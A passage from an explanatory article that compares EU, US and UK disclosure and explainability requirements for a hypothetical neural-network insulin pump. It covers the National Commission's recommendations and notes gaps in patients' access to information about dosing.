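The group's suggestion that regulators turn some safety requirements into explainability requirements is more useful before release. A developer might have to show, for instance, that a model's predictions rest on reliable clinical variables. If the explanations were faithful, this could expose a model that had learned from hospital routines instead of disease. The group's advice does not bind manufacturers.

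### The National Commission's recommendations

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare made 44 recommendations in September 2026, and the UK government accepted them in October. The recommendations cover regulation throughout a product's life, responsibility across the health system, and trust, transparency and predictability. They include staged authorisation, under which a manufacturer might supply a pump to a few hundred closely monitored patients and report the results before selling it more widely. Manufacturers have no new duties under the recommendations until the government changes the rules.

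UK data-protection law, which Parliament amended in 2025, gives people the right to get information about significant decisions that organisations make solely by automated means, to contest those decisions and to ask for human intervention. As in the EU, it is uncertain how these rights apply to a pump.

### One insulin pump under three sets of rules

Suppose a manufacturer designs a new pump that uses a neural network to set doses, and plans to retrain the network every year. The table compares what the manufacturer must disclose. The EU column assumes that the pump goes on sale after 2 August 2028 and that the AI Act's requirements still apply in full.

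| Information | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance and known limits | To the assessing body, and to deployers in the instructions | To the FDA, and to users in the labelling | Under general device rules on safety, quality and performance |
| Training data | In the technical documents, and in the instructions when appropriate | The FDA recommends describing them | The joint principles of 2024 encourage it |
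| Yearly retraining | In the instructions, if planned at the first assessment | In a change control plan, if the manufacturer wants approval in advance | The Commission's recommendations on regulation throughout a product's life may lead to new rules |
| Reasons for one dose | Not under Article 86; possibly under the GDPR | No general federal right | Possibly under data-protection law |
| An interpretable model | Not required | Not required | Not required; the MHRA group prefers one that performs comparably |

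The AI Act gives the patient less than the table suggests. Its definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, probably including someone who wears a pump at home. The instructions required by Article 13 would then go to the clinic, and the patient would depend on device law for a manual. That seems a serious gap, since the patient is the only person present for most doses.

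EU authorities can demand a high-risk system's source code if they need it to check whether the system complies and testing has not settled the question. They could use the code to work out how a readable controller chose a dose, but not why a neural network chose one.

All three sets of rules require a manufacturer to deal with a known error that affects safety, such as a network giving too much insulin to people who use one brand of sensor. If the manufacturer has not noticed the error, none of the documents will mention it. They might list the sensor brand as an input, but they would not show how it affects the dose. An interpretable model would show this, but a manufacturer can lawfully sell the pump in all three places without one.
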